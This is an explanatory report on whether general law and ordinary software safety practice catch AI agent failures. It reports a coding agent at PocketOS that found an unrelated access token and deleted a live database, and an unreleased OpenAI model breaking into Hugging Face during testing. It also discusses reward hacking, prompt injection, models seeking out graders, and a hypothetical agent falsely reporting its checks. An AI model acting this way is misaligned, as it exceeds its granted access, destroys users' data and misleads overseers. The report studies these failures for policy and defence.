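# AI agents as ordinary software: which failures existing rules and engineering practice catch, and which they miss

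## AI agents and the assumptions behind software rules

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with tools to complete a task. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, and the tools are ordinary programs such as a web browser, a mail client or a payment system. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle office paperwork. Many of the laws and engineering standards that apply to this work predate agents, and lawyers and engineers often treat an agent as ordinary software or as a tool that its operator uses.

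Agents can fail in some ways that a spreadsheet does not. An agent may earn a high score in a way its designers did not intend (reward hacking), give a user or grader a false belief that serves its task (deceptive behaviour), or use a password for a purpose nobody assigned (emergent tool misuse). Whether rules that leave out autonomy, goals and learning can deal with such failures depends on how an agent works and on what the writers of software rules assume.

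### The agent loop

Suppose a small company has forty unpaid supplier invoices, and its bookkeeper tells an agent to clear the backlog. The agent can reach the company's mailbox, its accounting system and its bank's payment service. The agent consists of a model and the ordinary code around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and permissions.

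The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool, a note of the agent's permissions and the bookkeeper's request. It sends this text to the model. The model's reply is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, for instance to list all unpaid invoices. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. The next reply therefore depends on the forty invoices just added. The replies that follow may be requests to open the first invoice, search the mailbox for a matching order and then pay. The loop continues until the model produces a message to the user, here reporting that thirty-seven invoices were paid and three queried. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single turn can include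 hundreds of tool calls.

*Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, explains that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a request and the harness executes it, so every payment passes through ordinary code that engineers can read, log and restrict. Engineers decide how tightly to restrict it. Codex uses a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program's effects. The sandbox covers the agent's own command line but not tools that a user connects from outside, which need their own limits.

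Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this accumulated text, called its context, which has a maximum length. Once a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and the model's later choices depend on what that version retains.

Many products that contain a language model are not agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the steps in advance. In an invoice workflow, the model might extract the amount from each invoice, and conventional code then compares it with the order and pays if the two match. In an agent, the model decides which steps to take, in what order, and how many. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works and notes that developers commonly give agents a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

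### Where the choices come from

No programmer wrote a line telling the invoice agent to search the mailbox before paying. Developers train a model on a large body of text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, break into a short cycle. The developers give the model a prompt, sample several responses, score each one with a number, and alter the model's weights (the numbers inside it that training sets) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Formally, training seeks the model π that maximises

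$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and *r* the score. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as, and *c* sets the balance between the two.

The developer chooses the score, which shapes the model's behaviour only indirectly. If the score *r* is 1 when the unpaid queue is empty and 0 otherwise, a run that pays every supplier scores 1, and so does a run that marks every invoice as settled and pays nobody. Which of these behaviours training strengthens depends partly on what the model already does by chance. Clay and colleagues tried to train models to produce a particular film quotation, giving credit only for the complete line. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after about 40 training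 steps without improvement. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. However, if training gives partial credit for near misses, it can bring out behaviour that had almost no probability at the start.

Training also changes traits that the score doesn't measure. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes this process. A trait spreads when it tends to accompany success, whether or not it causes the success. Their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in language models. If the runs that empty the invoice queue also tend to have overconfident summaries, training will tend to make the summaries more overconfident. Scores now often cover long stretches of work. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) traces the move from scoring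 single replies to training models over many steps with tools, planning and memory.

### Autonomy, goals and learning in context

These three words can be confusing because we also use them to describe people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven computer science definitions of an agent and found autonomy in all of them. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they treat it as a matter of degree, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. An invoice agent that waits for approval of each payment has less autonomy than one that pays without approval and sends the bookkeeper a summary on Friday. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require a human-like mind. Their example is a robot that crosses a room without having human-like beliefs about the room.

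Goal-directedness here likewise describes behaviour and makes no claim about inner experience. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure how far the model gets from random performance towards the best its abilities allow. If random choices would score 10, full use of its abilities would score 20, and the model scores 16, its goal-directedness is 0.6. In their tests, models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. A model that measured carefully when measuring was the whole task might measure less carefully when it was one step in a larger task. The definition separates trying from being able, which matters when someone needs to know whether an agent left three invoices unpaid because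 it couldn't pay them or because it didn't fully use the abilities it had.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, calling a system goal-directed means reporting that a certain formal model fits it well. This is a real objection to any law that depends on whether an agent "has" a goal, but a weaker objection to everyday use of the word. An engineer can predict that the invoice agent will try another route when the first payment fails, and can plan for that, without settling whether anything inside the agent counts as a goal.

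In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by what it reads during a task, with no change to its code or weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, who used it for a model's ability to infer a new task from a few examples or instructions. The mechanism is still only partly understood. Dherin, Munn and colleagues prove in *Learning without training* (2025) that, for a standard component of these models, processing a prompt with context is mathematically equivalent to processing it without the context but with slightly different weights, although the stored weights do not change. An agent that has read ten emails in which a manager approves late fees without question may therefore approve the eleventh fee, even though its model file is identical to the one the company tested.

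### Five assumptions in software rules

Software rules usually presuppose a written specification of what the system should do, against which someone can test it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software in medical devices, states in its 2002 guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* that nobody can complete validation without an established specification. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) observe in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that for most of the field's history a specification meant "given this input, produce this output", within certain constraints. That form suits autonomous agents poorly, because the company can state the result it wants but not the steps to reach it. Arora and colleagues propose that the specification also state what the agent may do, to which resources, on whose authority, and when control returns to a person.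 For the invoices, that might mean reading anything, proposing large payments for approval, and never altering a supplier's bank details. The specification would also have to state when the agent should give up, because they find that an implicit "keep trying" is a common source of runaway behaviour. Conventional programs also do things nobody specified, and large ones do so constantly, but an engineer can usually trace the unexpected behaviour to specific code.

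A second assumption is that software behaves the same way as long as its version number stays the same. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. It acknowledges that traditional device regulation was not designed for software that adapts. An agent is not clearly locked or adaptive. Its weights may be locked, but each step's input contains everything that came before, so in practice the agent rarely receives the same input twice.

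Stored memories widen the gap between how agents behave and what software rules assume. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares tool calls made with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories, and reports that biased memories shifted the calls of every model tested. Memory software often saved a personal preference without the context it applied to, so the agent later received it as a general instruction. *ContextEcho* (2026) gives evidence that a model's trained assistant manner does not reliably last through long coding sessions, though its main results come from one representative session.

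Conventional software doesn't always fit this assumption either, because a program that reads a settings file or a database can behave differently tomorrow without a new release. The FDA later addressed this for medical AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), under which manufacturers submit their planned changes in advance. That suits changes a manufacturer can foresee, but it is hard to see how anyone would write such a plan for what an agent picks up from its mail.

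Security engineers rely on a boundary between instructions and data. Telephone networks once lacked one, and callers could control them by whistling into the handset until engineers moved the control signals to a separate channel, as the security writer Bruce Schneier recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases had the same weakness when attackers typed commands into web forms, but programmers could fix the underlying flaw by using queries that always treat what a user types as data. A language model has no such boundary, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so a sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice can work as an instruction to the agent. This attack is known as prompt injection.

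Testers assume that a test doesn't change how the software behaves. For an agent, however, the test is part of the context, and the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports in a forum comment that models in some training environments reason about a "grader" and look for one. The comment is thin evidence by itself, but ordinary software offers precedents. Some timing bugs vanish when a programmer attaches a debugger, and Volkswagen's diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which people deliberately wrote to detect tests, a model can learn to do so in training without anyone asking for it.

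The last assumption, a legal one, is that a person is behind each consequential act. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that British law often decides liability by what someone expected, knew or intended. The bookkeeper did not intend the agent to pay one invoice twice, did not know it would, and had not read the emails that led to it. Ritchie and colleagues warn that this could open a gap in accountability. Yet software has acted without a human command before. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, describes the flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The system was involved in two fatal crashes. Because it followed fixed rules and did not learn, investigators could at least read the rule it had followed.

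### Three kinds of rule

Arguments about regulating agents often mix different kinds of rules. Suppose the invoice agent forwards a customer's file to the wrong supplier while looking for a missing order.

| Kind of rule | What brings it into play | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-neutral rule | Conduct or harm, whatever technology was used | Data protection law covers the disclosure, as it would if a clerk had sent the file |
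| AI law written without agents in mind | The presence of an AI system, and usually its intended use or level of risk | The duties depend on how the law classifies the system |
| Agent-specific rule | The fact that the system is an AI agent | A person might have to approve any message that sends customer records outside the company |

Ritchie and colleagues give UK data protection law as an example of a technology-neutral law, and they suggest mandatory human approval for certain agent actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, writing in April 2025, list the EU AI Act among frameworks that classify systems by risk and could engage further with agents' novel properties. Evidence that such an act fits agents badly doesn't show that data protection law does too, or that agents need their own rule. But a law that names no technology can still be hard to apply to agents. For example, a fraud statute may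 be hard to apply to an agent's false statement if a prosecutor has to prove what some person knew.

### A test of capture

This report compares these very different rules using its own test, which does not come from any statute or standard. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, identified by its mechanism. A framework captures a failure mode if it leads someone to look for it beforehand, notice it when it happens, answer for it, and correct its cause. A framework may lead to only some of these steps. For example, a court may order the company to compensate a supplier even though nobody ever finds out why the agent withheld the money.

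OpenAI's servers save computation by reusing earlier work when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one. Bolin reports that when Codex first supported tools from outside servers, an ordinary bug made its harness list the tools in an inconsistent order. This changed the opening text, so the servers could not reuse their work and requests took more computation than necessary.

Engineers could look for this fault beforehand, because OpenAI's documentation states that the tools must be identical between requests. They could also notice it from a lower rate of reuse or a higher bill. Users help by reporting bugs, which led to some of the harness's methods for managing context and reuse, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). OpenAI maintains and publishes the code, and Bolin describes the fault as his own team's, so it is clear who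 is responsible. The fix is to put the list of tools in a fixed order, and anyone can check that it worked by sending the same request twice and comparing the text.

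## The case for technology-neutral law

OpenAI's engineers put their list of tools in a fixed order because varying the order wasted computation. No law about AI agents required the change. Defenders of technology-neutral law expect companies to fix faults that hurt other people in much the same way, provided the law makes the companies pay for the harm. They would keep the existing rules on fraud, negligence, privacy and unfair trading, apply them to agents as they apply to clerks and spreadsheets, and leave each company to work out what went wrong inside its own system.

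### The law of the horse

The argument is older than language models. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, compared the new field of internet law to a "law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, horse racing and veterinary care. Easterbrook argued that lawyers understand such cases by studying contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs), and that a course on horse cases alone would miss the principles that connect them to the rest of the law. He also doubted that lawmakers could fit rules to a technology they barely understood.

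Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999) that law is only one of the things that constrain people, along with social norms, prices and physical surroundings. On the internet, he argued, the surroundings consist of code. One of his examples was a ban on selling pornography to children. The same ban gave much less protection online because a shopkeeper can usually tell that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not.

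Lessig's point also applies to agents. A company rule that a manager must approve late fees restrains a clerk partly because the clerk fears losing the job. An invoice agent has no job to lose, so whether it follows the rule depends on its training and harness.

"Technology-neutral" also has several meanings. Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), distinguished four aims behind the phrase: regulating effects rather than means, treating online and offline conduct alike, not favouring one technology, and making law that lasts. Chris Reed, in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), distinguished rules that are indifferent to technology, such as a ban on fraud, from rules that concern one technology but can be neutral about how anyone builds it, such as a law on electronic signatures. Some people would therefore call a logging duty for all AI agents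 neutral if it applied whatever their model or harness, while Easterbrook's followers, who take neutrality to mean indifference, would call it a law of the horse.

### Why general rules might work better

The first argument, made by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is that law should focus on "the bad actor or the harm" and not on the technology used. Under this approach, the law would treat a misdirected customer file the same way whether a clerk or an agent sent it. The institute points to lawyers who filed briefs containing citations that an AI model had made up. Courts punished them under ordinary rules of professional conduct. Similarly, when the body that oversees American stockbrokers issued a notice on AI in 2024, it created no new duties and referred firms to existing rules.

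In *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, Dickinson (2026) offers what he calls "a defense of doing less". He describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT. "Fraud is still fraud," he writes. "Harm is still harm." He thinks legal changes in response to technology should be rare, modest and general.

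A second argument is that AI-specific rules can be badly targeted. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, warned the White House's science office about what economists call targeting errors, in which rules forbid useful things and miss real harms at the same time. One of the laws it discusses is Colorado's 2024 AI act, which defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about matters such as employment, housing or loans. That definition could cover a simple statistical tool that ranks job applicants, but it probably would not cover a coding agent that wipes a company's database, because deleting files isn't a decision about anyone's job or loan.

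Definitions also become outdated. A rule for agents must define "agent", and the obvious test is whether the model chooses its own steps. The company with forty unpaid invoices could escape the rule by fixing the order of the steps in code, even though a model would still read strangers' email and prepare payments. Amending the definition later may be slow. Dickinson describes how American rulemaking now involves so many procedures that agencies avoid it. ICLE recommends expiry dates and regular reviews for AI rules. These would help, but they also weaken the objection to agent-specific rules, because those rules can have expiry dates too.

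The cost argument for technology-neutral law is weaker than it first appears. ICLE cites a 2022 estimate by another think tank, the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. Fixed legal costs do burden small firms more. But these costs arise because states define terms such as "personal information" differently, and the Cato Institute itself classes data privacy laws as general-purpose. The estimate is therefore evidence against inconsistent rules, whether or not they mention AI, and a single national rule for agents would avoid much of the problem.

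Dickinson also expects "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" to influence the rules meant to restrain them, because large companies have more to gain from shaping a technology law than any individual voter has from resisting them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), similarly doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. This is a good reason to distrust rules drafted by the companies they govern, but a weaker reason to prefer general law, since large companies can use that to their advantage too, for instance with contracts that pass the risk to their customers.

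Judges, by contrast, can wait for a dispute and decide it on known facts. A mistaken judgment usually does less damage than a mistaken statute, and later courts can narrow it. ICLE similarly argues that a legislature that waits keeps the option of writing a better rule once it has evidence. But if hospitals and payroll departments come to depend on agents in the meantime, a rule that would have been easy to adopt early becomes difficult.

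Neither think tank claims that all existing law suits AI. ICLE lists aviation rules that require the pilot to have a medical certificate and a car safety standard that requires foot-operated brakes. In January 2018 General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without a decision. ICLE would replace such rules with performance tests, such as whether a vehicle can stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. The Cato Institute suggests temporary exemptions and warns that agencies may stretch general laws too far. The neutral position therefore involves a good deal of work, because someone has to check each old rule for assumptions about who or what is acting.

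### Ferguson and the "rogue" agent

FTC Chair Ferguson gave the clearest official statement of this view for agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson said it was not yet time for new laws because product liability and consumer protection law had not been shown to fall short. He objected to language that treats agents like people, which he regards as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said that businesses that merely use agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

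Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy professionals, thinks this amounts in practice to a federal standard requiring companies to keep tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the company enforced. Ferguson's remark is not legally binding, and this is one commentator's interpretation of it, but a cautious company lawyer might well act on it.

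Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, develops the complaint about language with an incident from April 2026. A coding agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. After hitting a problem with its credentials, the agent found an access token for PocketOS's cloud service in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Brinsa argues that calling the agent "rogue" conveys how alarming this was but doesn't explain how the agent got the power to do it. Someone had issued a token that could delete live data, and someone had left it in a file. A security engineer could have objected to both long before AI agents existed.

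Ferguson's comparison with a tool fits this case badly, though, because he described a tool that does what someone tells it, and nobody told the agent to delete anything. A guard dog is a closer comparison. Its owner is responsible for a bite because the owner chose to keep the dog and left the gate open. It also matters which company counts as the owner. PocketOS used the agent and suffered the loss, while Cursor built the harness, Anthropic trained the model and a fourth company ran the cloud service. The principle that companies answer for their agents doesn't settle which of them should pay, and the answer may depend on what each could have foreseen.

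A company could also make the opposite mistake and blame the whole episode on human carelessness, when the stray token and the agent's choice both caused the loss. It might then remove the token and never ask why the agent searched through unrelated files.

### From the Rytr dissent to subpoenas

Ferguson had earlier mostly favored restraint on AI. In 2024, before he became chair, he dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce consumer reviews. He argued that a practice is unfair under Section 5 of the FTC Act only if it is proven to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, and that the chance of customers misusing a general tool did not meet that standard, according to Zweifel-Keegan. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC set the order aside. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself wrote deceptive material or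 had reason to know its users would break the law, as DiResta (2026) writes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The following April, Ferguson told lawmakers that the FTC should use its existing powers against deception and fraud but should not oversee AI as a whole, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*.

All of this is consistent with what he said in September. A supporter of general law can leave Rytr alone because nobody showed that it had harmed anyone, and still pursue another company once its agent harms someone.

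On 30 September an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models for safety. The investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are orders to supply evidence ahead of a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than fifty pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

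The inquiry widened on 26 October, when the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, according to an FTC spokesperson. OpenAI and Anthropic were then the only AI companies that had received demands for documents, and the FTC said it would send more to other organisations later. METR is not among the named recipients. An investigation of this kind gathers evidence and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

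If the FTC brings a case over something an agent did, it will have few precedents of its own. DiResta, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, surveyed the agency's AI enforcement in August 2026, and the active cases concerned what companies told their customers. Air AI, which sold a conversational AI product to small businesses, agreed to a proposed order with an $18 million judgment over claims about earnings, performance and refunds. Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as more accurate for everyday writing than its training justified. A media company and two partners sold advertising supposedly based on conversations overheard by people's devices, when they were reselling email lists at a markup. These cases show that a statute from 1914 can reach deceptive claims about AI, which is a success for general law, but they don't show whether it can reach an agent's misuse of a password.

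A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 comes closer. As DiResta summarises it, a wrong output alone doesn't necessarily break the law, but a company may deceive consumers if it misstates how often its system is wrong, or if the errors follow from a design decision to pursue aims that users would not expect. Suppose training has unintentionally made an invoice agent's reports overconfident. Without such a design decision, the company might be safe under this approach as long as its advertising didn't overstate the agent's accuracy.

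The same distinction matters to the current inquiry. The marketing materials demanded in the inquiry would support a conventional case if they showed that a company had promised stronger safeguards than it had. A case about the agents' conduct itself would be harder to make under the standard Ferguson set out in Rytr, because a break-in during a laboratory test may harm another company without obviously injuring any consumer.

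### Whether liability finds the cause

People who favour general law can accept everything researchers report about new failures such as reward hacking and deceptive behaviour, and still argue that the company is best placed to deal with them. A company that has to pay for harm has a reason to look for the cause, wherever it lies, and it knows its own system far better than a legislator does. Dickinson borrows this point about knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Anthropic gave some sign of this incentive when, according to Curi, it warned prospective investors that the FTC inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models, though the warning doesn't show that it has fixed anything.

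The incentive depends on what the company expects to pay. If an agent's bad habit costs other people an amount *H* each year, the expected bill is roughly

$$d \times t \times p \times H$$

where *d* is the chance that someone notices the harm, *t* is the chance that they can then trace it to the company's agent, and *p* is the share of a traced loss that the company ends up paying. Suppose the habit costs suppliers $100,000 a year, half of the harm comes to light, the suppliers can trace half of that, and the company pays 80% of what they trace. The expected bill is $20,000. A company that considers only its legal costs would not spend $30,000 a year on a fix, although the fix would save its suppliers $100,000. Customers and reputation may push it to do more.

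Economists' standard remedy is to raise damages in proportion to the harm that goes unnoticed. Here a court would multiply them by five. But the court needs some idea of how much harm goes unnoticed, and a higher award is no use against a company that can't pay it.

The numbers would differ greatly between failures. If the agent marks invoices as settled without paying them, the suppliers complain within weeks and everyone knows whom to blame. General law handles that well. If the agent instead reports that it has checked every invoice against an order when it checked only a few, the company overpays a little each month, and the false report stops the bookkeeper from looking. Deceptive behaviour lowers *d*, so the incentive weakens as the deception becomes more effective.

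Emergent tool misuse raises a different problem, because it often does no harm. If an agent uses a password it happened to find and finishes the job on time, nobody has a claim to bring and the company has no damages to pay, so the behaviour can continue until it does harm, such as deleting a database. The cause of an agent's action can also be hard to trace. An agent's behaviour depends on what it has read, so a supplier who wants to prove why it withheld a payment needs the emails and notes that were in its context at the time. The company holds those records, if anyone kept them.

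Liability also gives a company a reason to reduce its losses, but not necessarily to understand them. The cheapest response may be to settle the claim and remove the agent's authority to make payments. That is often a good outcome for the suppliers, but it does little for the next company that buys the same model and gives it the same authority.

### Neutral duties to disclose and keep records

Supporters of general law have a good answer to much of this. Duties to disclose and keep records can also be technology-neutral, and they make it more likely that someone will notice a harm and trace it. For example, a legislature could require anyone who moves customers' money to record who authorised each payment and why, whether a clerk or an AI agent makes the payment.

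Securities law is already technology-neutral. It requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their material risks, whatever their business. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing about its exposure to liability for AI agents and about models that had escaped testing. A law that names no technology therefore produced public information about agents. But it applies only to companies that raise money from the public, and it focuses on what might hurt their investors.

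ICLE's preferred model is a 2004 American law on commercial spaceflight. Congress barred most safety regulation of passenger spacecraft until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. In return, operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain informed consent. Aviation officials still licensed launches and investigated accidents, and operators remained liable for damage. ICLE cites the law to show, convincingly, that holding back on rules doesn't mean doing nothing. But the law applies only to spacecraft, so ICLE's preferred precedent for restraint is itself technology-specific. Informed consent, the law's central safeguard, also transfers poorly to AI agents, because a supplier whose invoice an agent mishandles may not even know that an agent was involved.

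Ferguson's own government has moved towards specific duties. According to Curi, a presidential task force on AI, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced a mandate in October 2026 for the whole AI industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. Such a duty would reveal near misses, which liability alone would not. It is also not technology-neutral, since it applies to companies because they make AI.

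Even a technology-neutral duty needs detail before anyone can follow it. A name, a date and an approval might be an adequate record of a clerk's payment. The same record for an agent would show that it paid, but not the ten emails it had read beforehand or what the harness had cut from its context to save space. Courts could decide what counts as adequate after a loss, but by then the text of those emails and the cut context may be gone. Agencies could decide earlier through guidance, leaving the law general. Dickinson would not welcome that, because he considers governing by informal guidance less transparent and less accountable than proper lawmaking.

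## The case for ordinary software safety and security practice

A company that saved everything its invoice agent read can work out afterwards why a payment went wrong, but security engineers would rather make that payment impossible. They treat the model as a component that will sometimes do the wrong thing, much as disks fail and tired employees click on bad links, and they build the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do little damage. Their version of the view that agents are ordinary software doesn't rely on courts or on anyone understanding why a model makes its choices.

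Familiar measures apply to the invoice agent. Under least privilege, a component gets only the access its task needs, so the agent's bank credential might let it pay existing suppliers up to a limit but not add new ones. Isolation keeps trial runs on a copy of the accounts. Backups let the company restore whatever the agent deletes, provided the agent's credentials don't give it access to them. A confirmation step holds any large payment until the bookkeeper approves it through a channel the agent can't operate. Logs record each tool call and the text that preceded it.

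All of this is conventional code, in the harness or in the bank's own systems, and it works the same way regardless of why the model made its request. An instruction in the prompt not to overpay is much weaker, because the model usually, but not always, follows it. George Spafford, an analyst at the research company Gartner, says in Mawson's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026) that "Written corporate policies cannot physically stop an agent from making a destructive error." The chipmaker NVIDIA now offers a safety platform that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they cross a permitted boundary. Isolation can fail too, as it did when an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, but engineers at least know how to look for flaws in a sandbox.

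### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers have long looked beyond bugs, which helps answer critics who sometimes object that a misbehaving agent may have none. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents come from interactions between parts that all work as specified. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Engineers knew that the jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent could make the leg sensors signal briefly. The software most probably took this signal for a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors behaved as expected, and the software met its written requirements.

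Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A pilot or a program issues commands based on its picture of some process, and an accident can follow when the picture is wrong. Her method starts from the losses people want to avoid, maps who or what controls each process, and then examines four ways each command could do harm: the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives a harmful one, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For the invoice agent's command to pay, analysts could soon list an overdue bill, a payment with no matching order, a payment sent before the manager's approval arrives, and a loop that keeps paying the same supplier, all without knowing how the model works.

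Carmakers faced a similar problem with driver assistance. Their older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed sensor, but a working camera can still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality", along with reasonably foreseeable misuse. Manufacturers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Much of the work is finding unknown hazardous situations through analysis, test drives and monitoring of cars on the road.

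An engineer could describe much agent misbehaviour in these terms, with an unexpected access error as the triggering condition. But it is harder to be confident that the search for such conditions has gone far enough with an agent than with a car. A car acts through its steering, brakes and motor, while an agent with a command line can do almost anything its credentials allow, and the situations it meets include whatever strangers choose to write to it.

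### "Normal technology"

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the broadest defence of this outlook. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and contrasts this with treating it as a separate, highly autonomous species. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. For safety, the original essay favours standard engineering measures, including least privilege, monitoring and fail-safes. It also argues that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor work before anyone trusted it with something important.

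That last argument depends on people handing over power deliberately. A company may decide, after months of good results, to let an agent approve small payments. But it may also hand over power by accident, by leaving a password in a file that the agent can read.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which charts views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. They say many AI company leaders score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Defenders of existing professions and procedures do the reverse. The three want more work by people who score high on both, and they founded a research organisation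 to do it.

Their "broad portfolio of defenses" is the important part for agents. Alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, is only one of these defenses, and they call society's resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a company can't count on every model that touches its systems to behave well, so it has good reason to protect its database against all of them.

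However, Kapoor and colleagues also hold that organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities do, which counts against relying on ordinary practice alone. Least privilege and separate backups are old ideas, but many companies still haven't adopted them. If the use of agents spreads faster than these practices do, the controls may be missing when they are needed.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

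The deletion at PocketOS on Friday 24 April 2026, which Brinsa used to criticise talk of "rogue" agents, is a good test of the engineers' view because both the customer and the cloud provider, Railway, published accounts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the Cursor agent decided on its own to fix its credential problem by deleting a Railway storage volume, and searched for a token that would let it do so. A single command then deleted the volume in nine seconds.

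| What happened | Ordinary control that would have stopped it | What the control leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met a credential error | The harness ends the run on an access error and asks a person | Why the agent tried to repair the error by deleting storage |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | A secure store for tokens, and a sandbox that exposes only the task's files | Why it went looking for a token |
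| The token worked on live data | A token limited to the test environment | Why the agent didn't check what the volume held |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A delay, or approval by a person | Why written rules against destructive actions had no effect |
| The volume's backups went too | Backups stored elsewhere, with practice restores | Nothing about the agent, since people chose this arrangement |

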